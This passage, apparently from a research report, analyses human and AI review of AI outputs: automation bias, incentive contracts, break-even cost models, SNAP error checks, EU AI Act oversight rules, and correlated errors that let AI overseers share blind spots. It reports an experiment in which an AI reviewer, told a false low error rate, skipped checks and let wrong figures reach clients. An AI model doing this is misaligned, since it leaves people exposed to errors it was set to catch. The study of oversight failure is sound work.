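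Lijo finds that this exact constancy does not hold under other detection curves, and that if the reviewer stops at the first error she finds, slightly more errors go undetected when the AI is better. With the detection function of Huang and colleagues, undetected errors decline as the AI improves, but more slowly than its error rate. If the AI makes a quarter as many errors, half as many go undetected. In both models, much of the AI's improvement goes to reducing the reviewer's effort.

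Making errors easier to find does improve quality. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of drafts that go out wrong also halves, to 0.42%. At an AI error rate of 10%, the reviewer's checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At 1%, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking has become more worthwhile.

### When an assisting AI screens the draft first

Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, similarly holds that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. Lijo's model supports this for tools, such as links from each claim to its source, that speed up the search for every kind of error. But many assisting AIs find some of the errors themselves and leave the rest to the person.

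Lijo does not work through that case, but the formula covers it. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error, and an assisting AI finds and fixes 80% of these errors before the reviewer starts, leaving an error rate of 2%. If she knows this, she checks each draft for 4.3 minutes instead of 12.3, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. The assistance saves her eight minutes per draft but stops no additional errors, because she checks less. Her unflagged catch rate, the share she finds of the errors the AI missed, falls to 58%, from the 92% she would have found working alone.

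The result gets worse if the errors the assisting AI misses are also harder for a person to find. Suppose those errors take the reviewer ten minutes to find on average, and the others still take five. Without assistance, she would check for 13.1 minutes and let 1.1% of drafts go out wrong. With it, she checks for 1.7 minutes and lets 1.7% of drafts go out wrong. She catches only 15% of the errors the AI misses, down from 73% without assistance.

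The assistance saves more than 11 minutes of checking per draft, while the extra errors add about three and a half minutes per draft if each error is counted as ten hours. So if ten hours covers all the harm an error does, the employer should accept the extra errors. If a wrong decision does harm that the ten hours leave out, such as a family's missed rent, the reviewer is checking too little even though her calculation is correct.

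All of this assumes that the reviewer knows how good the assisting AI is. If she believes it fixes 98% of errors when it fixes only 80%, she will stop checking because she thinks only 0.2% of drafts are still wrong, but 2% will go out wrong. Lijo proves that such over-trust never increases checking time or reduces the errors that get through, whatever the detection curve. In the main example, a reviewer who thinks an AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the harm from the extra errors is included. A reviewer who distrusts the AI by the same factor loses only about seven minutes.

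Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion for workers who divide a limited capacity among many projects. If workers judge the AI correctly, they put less effort into each project when it is more capable but complete more projects, and total output rises. If they overrate it, they reduce their effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly.

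Someone has to check an AI's work before anyone can know that it no longer needs checking. Lijo calculates that confirming an error rate below 0.85% with 95% confidence takes 352 audited drafts without an error. The audits have to cover the kind of work the AI will do unchecked.

### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and notes that the experiment is not direct evidence about people. The reviewer received one-page briefs with nine financial figures from three companies' filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. Claude could look up the true figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and an error that reached the client as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average once more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

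When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine figures, rather than increasing its effort gradually. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of its reviews, and at 10% and above it looked up every figure in every review. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

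Lijo also told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

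Across these conditions, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. The harm therefore came entirely from checking less, which is the mechanism in the model. This supports the model less than it seems to, because the reviewer's instructions stated the costs and it mostly did the arithmetic they implied. The test bears more directly on organizations that let one AI review another, where a mistaken statement about the first AI's reliability can stop the second from checking.

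### Paying people to stay alert

If a reviewer's private interest in checking fades as the AI improves, her employer could pay her to check. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that when pay depends on results, keeping people alert costs more as the AI gets better. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version of this result.

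In their model the employer cannot see effort. The AI errs with probability p, and the reviewer corrects an error with a probability that depends on her effort. Suppose, as a simple case, that an effort of e corrects a share e of the AI's errors and costs her e²/2, and that the employer pays R for each correct result. More effort raises her chance of being paid only when the AI has erred, so she chooses e = pR. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer must pay 0.8/p per correct result, which is 16 if the AI errs 5% of the time, 80 at 1%, and 800 at 0.1%. That effort costs the reviewer 0.32. The employer also pays almost every time, because nearly all results would have been correct without her.

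Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p whenever pay is linear in the number of correct results. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case. Spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons with other reviewers do not prevent this growth. Under any scheme that depends only on whether final results are correct, the required pay grows without limit as p approaches zero, though it may grow more slowly than 1/p.

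Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes three ways a rational employer might respond: delay adopting the better AI, rely on it alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

The theorems don't cover every pay scheme. They assume that pay can never fall below zero. If the employer could charge a fixed fee for the job, or cut a base salary far enough, it could recover the excess. They also cover only pay for correct results, but an employer could instead pay a bounty for each AI error that the reviewer catches. In the simple case above, the bounty would again have to be 0.8/p, so it too rises as errors get rare. But the employer pays it only when she catches something, so the average bill stays at 0.64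 per task however accurate the AI is. In practice, though, somebody must confirm that each catch is real, and at an error rate of 0.1% the reviewer would collect the bounty only once in 1,250 tasks on average, too rarely for most people to live on.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors so that reviewers catch errors more often. The employer gives the reviewer a wrong AI output in, say, 5% of tasks and pays her a bonus of 16 when she corrects it. Her effort then depends on the rate of planted errors instead of the AI's accuracy. Bonuses again average 0.64 per task, and preparing the errors costs extra. In tests, the method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data, but the workers were simulated to behave as the model predicts.

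The scheme works only if the reviewer cannot tell planted errors from real ones without checking, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI has made. If an assisting AI flags the planted errors, the reviewer can earn her bonus by accepting its flags. To reward independent checking, the employer therefore has to plant errors that the assisting AI misses.

### Giving the human the last word

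An employer can also change who decides. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a person and an AI that each try to identify the best of several projects. The AI succeeds with a fixed probability, and the person succeeds with a probability equal to her effort. Their preferences differ somewhat, because the AI picks the employer's favorite project and the person would pick her own.

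If the AI has authority, the reviewer's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing. As the AI improves, she is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". If she has authority, her effort also lets her replace the AI's choice with one she likes better, so she tries harder. In a simple version of the model where the AI succeeds 95% of the time, her effort is 0.05 if the AI has authority. It is 0.525 if she has authority and the AI's choice is worth half as much to her as her own.

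The drawback of this extra effort is that the employer gets the person's favorite project more often. Suppose that project is worth 90% as much to the employer as the AI's choice. Without any AI, the employer's payoff is 0.9. An AI that succeeds half the time lowers this to 0.8 if the person has authority and to 0.725 if the AI does, because in both cases she tries less. With an AI that succeeds 95% of the time, the payoff is 0.924 if the person has authority and 0.952 if the AI does. So giving the person authority is better with a mediocre AI but can be worse with a very good one. Between these cases, the employer may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or even one whose choices the person dislikes, to keep her working.

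The argument only partly applies to a reviewer. In the model, authority motivates her because she wants a different outcome from the one the AI would choose. If she values the AI's choice as much as her own, authority adds nothing to her effort. A benefits referee should have no personal stake in who wins an appeal, as the law expects. The complete decision-making authority that Nevada's agency stresses may therefore do little by itself to make referees look harder, though it does let them act on errors they find.

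### Skill as a by-product of work

All of these models assume that the reviewer's ability stays the same however little she checks, but other models let it change. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) find that more AI assistance can lower productivity when people's skill depends on how much effort they make.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for how much practice people need, building on a result by Singh and colleagues. People learn when they work on a case where the AI fails, and lose skill on cases that they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work on a share of all cases equal to

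γ/(φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from a failure, and γ is how fast skill fades without practice. A more reliable AI provides fewer failures to learn from, so the required share rises. If people learn from a failure twice as fast as they forget, they must work on 83% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 98% when it fails 1% of the time. For radiology, the paper puts the share at more than nine cases in ten, read without decisive help from the AI. At that level the AI saves hardly any labor.

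These shares depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. The paper relaxes this assumption and finds that the required share still rises with the AI's reliability unless people learn exactly as much from a correct output as from a failure, but the rise can be very small. If they learn half as much from a correct output, the required shares in the same example are 48% and 50%. A department could then keep its skills by having people actively work on about half of its cases, almost regardless of how reliable the AI is.

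The loss of skill may be greatest among people who have not yet been trained. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, contrasts the rapidly falling cost of automating work with the cost of verifying it, which human limits keep high. When companies automate junior work, they also remove the training that produces the next generation of expert reviewers. The gap between the two costs widens because the paper assumes that verification remains tied to scarce human capacity. An assisting AI could weaken that assumption by reducing the time each check takes. But a company that measured only the time saved would count the screening example above as a success, because checking time fell by almost 90%, even though 50% more errors got through.

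## Calculating when the human check stops paying

Whether a human check is worth paying for depends on what the reviewer adds to the assisting AI's findings and what her time costs. The small model below is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

### A break-even model

An AI makes decisions, and a share q of them are wrong. Each error that nobody stops costs L. An assisting AI flags a share f of the errors. The reviewer acts on a share a of the flagged errors and finds a share u of the unflagged ones, so u is the unflagged catch rate. The total catch rate is

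fa + (1 − f)u

The net value of review per case is the catch rate times qL, minus the cost of the check.

Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong and each error costs $1,000. Without review, errors cost an average of $50 per case. An unaided reviewer who catches 60% of them at $10 per check saves an average of $30 per case, or $20 after subtracting the cost of the check.

With assistance, a check costs $4. The assisting AI flags 70% of errors, and the reviewer acts on 95% of those. If she finds unflagged errors at her unaided rate (u = 0.6), the catch rate is 84.5% and the net value is $38.25. If she has mostly stopped looking for them (u = 0.1), the catch rate is 69.5% and the net value is $30.75. That is still much better than the old process's $20, so an organization that compared only the two processes would call the change a success.

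But the organization could also block every flagged decision automatically and employ no reviewer. That would stop 70% of errors and be worth $35 a case, leaving aside the AI's running costs and the correct decisions it blocks by mistake. The reviewer's effect on the catch rate, compared with this option, is the human contribution:

(1 − f)u − f(1 − a)

The reviewer catches some unflagged errors but wrongly lets through some flagged ones. At u = 0.1, she catches an extra 3% of all errors and lets through 3.5%, so the organization pays her $4 a case for a slightly worse result. She is worth her cost only if u exceeds about 0.38.

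| Unflagged catch rate | Total catch rate | Human contribution | Net value per case | The human step pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 84.5% | +14.5 points | $38.25 | $552 |
| 0.4 | 78.5% | +8.5 points | $35.25 | $941 |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | +2.5 points | $32.25 | $3,200 |
| 0.1 | 69.5% | −0.5 points | $30.75 | never |

In the last row, high stakes don't justify a human check, although people often defend one on those grounds. Once u falls below about 0.12, the human contribution is negative, so higher stakes increase the loss from using a reviewer.

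A reviewer can also prevent harm by clearing false alarms. If 80% of flags are correct, 1,000 cases produce 35 correct flags and about nine false ones. At u = 0.1, the reviewer would be worth her cost if each false alarm she cleared saved about $490, and a wrongly blocked benefit payment could easily do that much harm. But she only has to read the 44 flagged cases to clear false alarms. The other 956 contain 15 errors, and reading them at $4 each pays only if she finds at least 26% of those errors. An organization can therefore decide separately whether a person should read the flagged cases and whether she should read the rest.

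All of this assumes that the assisting AI is good at finding the other AI's errors. If the two share blind spots and f is only 0.4, then at u = 0.1 the catch rate is 44% and the net value is $18, less than that of unaided review. Lijo defines a "break-even defect cost", the cost per error at which a faster but less accurate process stops paying. Here assistance saves $6 a case and lets through eight more errors per 1,000 cases, so the break-even is $750 per error. An agency whose errors cost more than that should go back to unaided review.

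### Better totals with a smaller human contribution

Suppose the assisting AI improves until it flags 90% of errors, and the reviewer responds by searching less, so u falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The catch rate rises from 84.5% to 86.5%, but the human contribution falls from 14.5 points to −3.5. A manager who tracked only the catch rate would see an improvement and might credit the reviewer with part of it.

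The human check also becomes harder to justify as the AI under review improves. If the AI errs on 2% of cases instead of 5%, the break-even u in the original example rises from 0.38 to 0.78. Below an error rate of 1.5%, a $4 check on every case would not pay even if the reviewer found every unflagged error. It might still be worth employing her to check a sample.

### What realistic values look like

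The two values of f in the example are within the range researchers have measured with planted errors. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of 90 mistakes inserted into AI research papers, and 83% of its flags on unaltered papers were correct. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

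A reviewer may also act on fewer than 95% of correct flags. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, a 2012 study, six readers dismissed 17% of the software's correct flags, mostly for nodules that were hard to see. If a is 0.83, the break-even u in the example is 0.66, higher than the reviewer's unaided catch rate of 0.60. The human step would then fall short of break-even even if assistance did not affect her search at all.

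Few studies measure u directly, and the closest substitutes disagree. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The physicians did about as well on omissions as on false statements, whereas the AI judges in the paper did much worse on omissions. This suggests that people can find some of what an AI tends to miss. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) is more pessimistic about legal drafts, because nothing in a draft points to a precedent it leaves out, so a lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the research. Both could be right, since a physician may know from training what a message should mention, but a lawyer can't notice that a draft omits a case she has never heard of.

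Human reviewers seem to add most when the question is what the work should contain. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that tell AI coding agents how to work. In 109 of 139 cases where a person and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person caught a concern that the AI missed. Three AI reviewers later examined the same changes and together found only 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. These figures don't give u, because nobody counted the problems that both kinds of reviewer missed, but they show that f can be very low for some kinds of error.

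Assistance can also make the overall result worse. CBS News reported an early study in which 33 students proofread a business letter, about half of them with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker. Students with high verbal test scores averaged five errors without the software and 16 with it, according to Government Technology. The groups were tiny, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

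### How u changes with the level of assistance

When an assisting AI sorts the queue, u cannot exceed the share of the AI's missed errors that reach a person. If a reviewer sees one in ten unflagged cases and finds 60% of the errors in them, u is 0.06. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about public services, where oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence.

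If the AI points to evidence, u depends on whether the reviewer also opens the rest of the file. If the AI flags suspected errors, u depends on whether she keeps reading after she has dealt with the flags. If it recommends a verdict or supplies a finished draft, she can easily finish without doing her own search. At the last level, where she signs off on work that an AI has already reviewed, she may see only a summary, and can then find only the errors that the summary reveals.

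These are tendencies, and they do not establish a level at which the human check stops being worthwhile. A referee who conducted the hearing and writes down her verdict before opening a complete AI draft may well have a higher u than a caseworker who gets only a summary and two minutes to read it.

### Food assistance

US states have a strong financial reason to catch errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, a state whose overpayments and underpayments add up to 6% or more of its benefits will have to pay at least 5% of those benefits itself. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used federal audit records to simulate three ways of checking cases before the money goes out:

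- A statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest ones.
- An AI reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, and reviewers check only the flags.
- Reviewers check all the flags, then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file and that 80% of its flags are correct. Checking a flag takes five minutes and, if the flag is correct, fixes the error 80% of the time. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. At $40 an hour, each error corrected through a flag costs about $5.20 in staff time. If one in ten searched parts contained an error, each error corrected through a search would cost about $133.

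In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above the 6% threshold. Flags alone brought 19 of them below the threshold, risk ranking brought 25, and the combination brought 26. Where both risk ranking and the combination worked, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

Flags alone aren't enough because some errors leave no trace, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. For those errors f is zero, and only a person's search can find them. If reviewers found nothing in unflagged cases, the combination would bring only 19 jurisdictions below the threshold, the same ones as flags alone. The result for the other seven assumes that a reviewer searches a case just as well after an AI has found nothing wrong with it. The simulation doesn't test this assumption, which automation bias would undermine.

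In the combined method, reviewers don't search a flagged case any further, so if the flag is for a small error, they can miss a larger one in the same file. This is partly why the District of Columbia stayed above the threshold: it needed to eliminate about 57% of its error dollars, and the combined method eliminated 55%. A variant in which reviewers also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, but it usually cost more.

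Reviewers who wrongly dismiss flags do more damage than an AI that misses errors. When Chohlas-Wood lowered the AI's detection rate from 80% to 60%, the combination still worked in 25 jurisdictions. An equal drop in the reviewers' success with flags reduced that to 24, because an ordinary search may still find an error that the AI misses, but nobody rechecks one that a reviewer has wrongly dismissed. The costs exclude building the tool, and it is not yet known whether an AI can flag SNAP errors this reliably.

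### What averages hide

An agency that decides 10,000 cases a year might let through an average of 150 errors. If the errors are unrelated, the number will be between about 125 and 175 in nearly every year. But the average would also be 150 if the agency usually let 50 errors through and, about once in ten years, its AI misapplied a new rule to 1,000 cases and neither the assisting AI nor the reviewer caught the mistake. The break-even model gives the same result for both patterns, although in the bad year 1,050 people get a wrong decision and the agency loses over $1 million. Each error may also cost more than usual that year, because the appeals all arrive at once.

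At this scale, a correlation of only 0.01 between the misses on any two cases makes the yearly total about ten times as variable as it would be if misses were independent. This calculation uses the same factor as the 1985 formula for correlated opinions.

A repeated mistake is also easier to detect if somebody reviews cases without the AI. If one decision in ten contains the same mistake and an unaided reviewer would notice it 60% of the time, reviewing a random sample of 50 decisions has a 95% chance of revealing it. At $10 a check, the sample costs $500, compared with $40,000 for the 10,000 assisted checks that missed the mistake. The sample doesn't help if unaided reviewers also miss the mistake.

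Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but only 29.6% of the other's.

### Reasons for a human that do not depend on catching errors

An organization may want a person involved even if she catches no errors. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) gives people three functions: to decide what a system is supposed to do, to answer for the results, and to stop the system if every automated check has failed. Appeals are another reason to involve a person. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends verifying that an appeal leads to re-examination by a different judge. It also warns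 against judging the process by the number of appeals, since people may not know how to file one or may fear the consequences.

These are good reasons to have people in the process, but they rarely require someone to approve every decision, and Ghanem says explicitly that the three functions do not. In the example with u = 0.1, keeping the reviewer costs $4.25 more per case than automatically blocking flagged cases, or $42,500 for 10,000 cases. That would pay for 4,250 unaided checks, which could be used for appeals.

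The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, regardless of how the costs and benefits compare. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article sets no minimum catch rate. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though both start from the match the system proposed. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration and border control.

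Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

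The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act does too little about the design and working conditions that cause automation bias, because it gives AI providers the duty to make reviewers aware of the bias. If a reviewer has only two minutes for each case, a provider can warn her about automation bias, but only her employer can give her more time.

### Measuring the unflagged catch rate

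To measure u, an organization needs errors that it knows about and the assisting AI has missed. Errors that occur naturally are hard to collect. In the example, even an auditor who never made a mistake would have to read about 3,200 unflagged cases to find 50. Planting errors takes less work. US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues cite both precedents but found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers at AI companies.

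If an agency planted 50 errors that its assisting AI had missed and reviewers found five, u would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. The agency could then conclude that u is below the break-even of 0.38. The true figure may be even lower, because people tend to behave differently when they suspect a test. The agency should exclude errors that the AI flagged from this count. An end-to-end test, which counts only the errors that get past both the AI and the reviewer, is useful for safety but does not show how much the reviewer contributed.

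The agency could find out why u is low by giving the same 50 errors to reviewers who work without the AI. Suppose unaided reviewers catch 60% of errors in general but only 35% of the errors the AI misses, and assisted reviewers catch 10% of the errors the AI misses. The drop from 60% to 35% comes from people and the AI tending to miss the same errors, and an assisting AI that makes different mistakes might reduce it. The drop from 35% to 10% comes from reliance on the AI, so the agency would need to change how reviewers use it.

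One such change is to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the AI's. Ghanem recommends tracking how often they do this and how often they disagree with the AI, and predicts that a reviewer's errors will match the AI's more closely if she sees its verdict first. The paper has only indirect evidence for this prediction. An agency could test it by hiding the AI's output in a random sample of cases until the reviewer has recorded her verdict.

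Override rates are easier to collect, but they only set an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers overrule it in 0.5%, they cannot be catching more than a tenth of its errors. A high override rate doesn't prove that the review is good, since reviewers may be overturning correct decisions or simply accepting an assisting AI's flags. The reviewer in the example with u = 0.1 would overrule about 3.5% of all decisions, which looks healthy, but only about one in 640 unflagged decisions. Kasneci and Kasneci note that a reviewer who approves most outputs unchanged may have a good model or may barely be checking them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI. For errors discovered later, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether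 a person had reviewed the work and how much AI had helped with the review.

The choice of planted errors also affects the estimate of how many errors the reviewer catches. Ghanem defines a coincident-failure ratio, which here is the share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses, divided by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. A ratio of 1 means that the AI and the reviewer fail independently. Suppose nine cases in ten are routine and the rest are hard. The AI errs on 3% of routine cases and 23% of hard ones, and the reviewer misses 20% of errors in routine cases and 90% in hard ones. Because the AI errs more often on hard cases, she misses 52% of its errors, but she would miss only 27% of errors planted evenly across all cases. The ratio is 1.9, although neither has influenced the other. An agency that planted errors evenly would conclude that she catches 73%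 of errors, when she catches only 48% of those the AI makes.

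## Measurements of errors that AI models share

A reviewer learns something about a decision even when the assisting AI doesn't flag it. In the break-even example, where the assisting AI flags 70% of the errors, 15 of the 956 unflagged decisions (1.6%) are wrong. If the two AIs share blind spots and the assisting AI flags only 40% of the errors, 30 of the 975 unflagged decisions (3.1%) are wrong. The reviewer sees a similar long list of unflagged decisions in both cases. If she trusts the second list as much as the first, she underestimates the risk by about half, and nobody else will catch the errors she misses.

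### Similarity beyond accuracy

Two good models agree most of the time simply because both are right, so a raw agreement rate exaggerates how alike their mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure that removes this effect:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is what that share would be if they erred independently. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 82%. If c_obs is 91%, k is 0.5.

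Their own measure, CAPA, differs by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every answer option, not just its top choice. A value of zero still means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explains little of this, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

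In a test closer to review, nine models graded 39 models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

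### The same wrong answer

When two models make different mistakes on the same case, their disagreement can alert the reviewer, but she gets no such warning when they make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guesses |
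|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well resumes fit job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may reflect a standard the models share rather than shared mistakes, since fit is partly a matter of opinion.

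Sharing a developer or architecture increased models' agreement on errors only modestly. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise comparable models, and a shared architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even when Kim and colleagues held these factors constant. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will differ. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

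Both studies tested models of the Llama 3 generation, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Newer models still fail together, including on questions that require them to produce their own answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition math problems (5.2%). That is about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs of models, so an organization that measured only pairs would underestimate how many errors a whole panel would miss. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

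The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was wrong on 9.1% of the items on which all nine models agreed. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

### False agreement

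Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a simple form of the problem, in which two AIs judge the same claims as true or false. False agreement is the share of false claims that both accept:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The error rates p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each AI accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If their errors were independent, the AIs would both accept a share p₁p₂ of false claims. Any overlap beyond that comes from correlation.

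Suppose the AI under review accepts 10% of false claims and the assisting AI accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims, so the assisting AI misses one in 20 of the other AI's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, and the assisting AI misses one in four, although its own error rate is still 5%. The rate of false agreement, where both accept the same false claim, cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates. Here that limit is 5%, at which the assisting AI would miss half of the other's errors. The rate also cannot fall below the sum of the two error rates minus 100%, but this limit is useful only if the sum exceeds 100%.

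An organization has to know which claims are false to use any of these formulas. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this requirement by using complement pairs, two statements of which exactly one is true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72. An AI that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, and two AIs that both do so share that error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, gives a minimum for false agreement without requiring labels. For example, an agency could ask two AIs whether a claimant filed an appeal on time and, separately, whether the claimant filed it late.

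The floor misses consistent errors. Suppose two AIs judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them, so false agreement is 10%. In six of the ten, both also accept the true statement, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one AI accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which looks like a correct answer to anyone who doesn't know the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the highest possible minimum without labels or further assumptions. The only maximum is the share of pairs on which both AIs accept the same statement, which is usually too high to be informative. A low floor is therefore weak evidence of safety. Training an AI to answer such pairs consistently can bring the floor close to zero while many shared errors remain.

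### Better readings of the same models

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to reduce false agreement by using the models' internal activations. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets. They compared each model's own yes-or-no answers with the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether a claim is true. Because the models tend to say yes too often, the researchers adjusted the threshold so that both methods accepted the same number of claims.

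| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected from error rates alone | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Overlap added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Of the 4.2-point fall, 3.9 points come from the first row, which depends only on how accurate each method is. The correlation rose slightly, but within the margin of uncertainty. So the probes made fewer errors, but their tendency to err together, beyond what their accuracy would predict, did not fall. When two probes checked the same claims, disagreement between them exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors. The comparison also somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on labeled examples and the models answered without any.

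Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that model family is a poor basis for choosing an overseer, but this conclusion may depend on the error rates. Their probes accepted roughly a fifth of false claims, so much of the false agreement would have occurred by chance. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, correlation accounts for most of the false agreement, and the same drop from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce it from 2.9% to 2.2%, nearly a quarter. Diversity could therefore be more useful among accurate models, if an organization can find ones whose errors differ.

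Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by the confidence of the less confident probe. Among the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both accepted. A reviewer with limited time would find more than twice as many shared errors by reading that tenth as by reading a random sample of the same size. She would need access to the models' activations, which most companies that sell frontier models don't provide.

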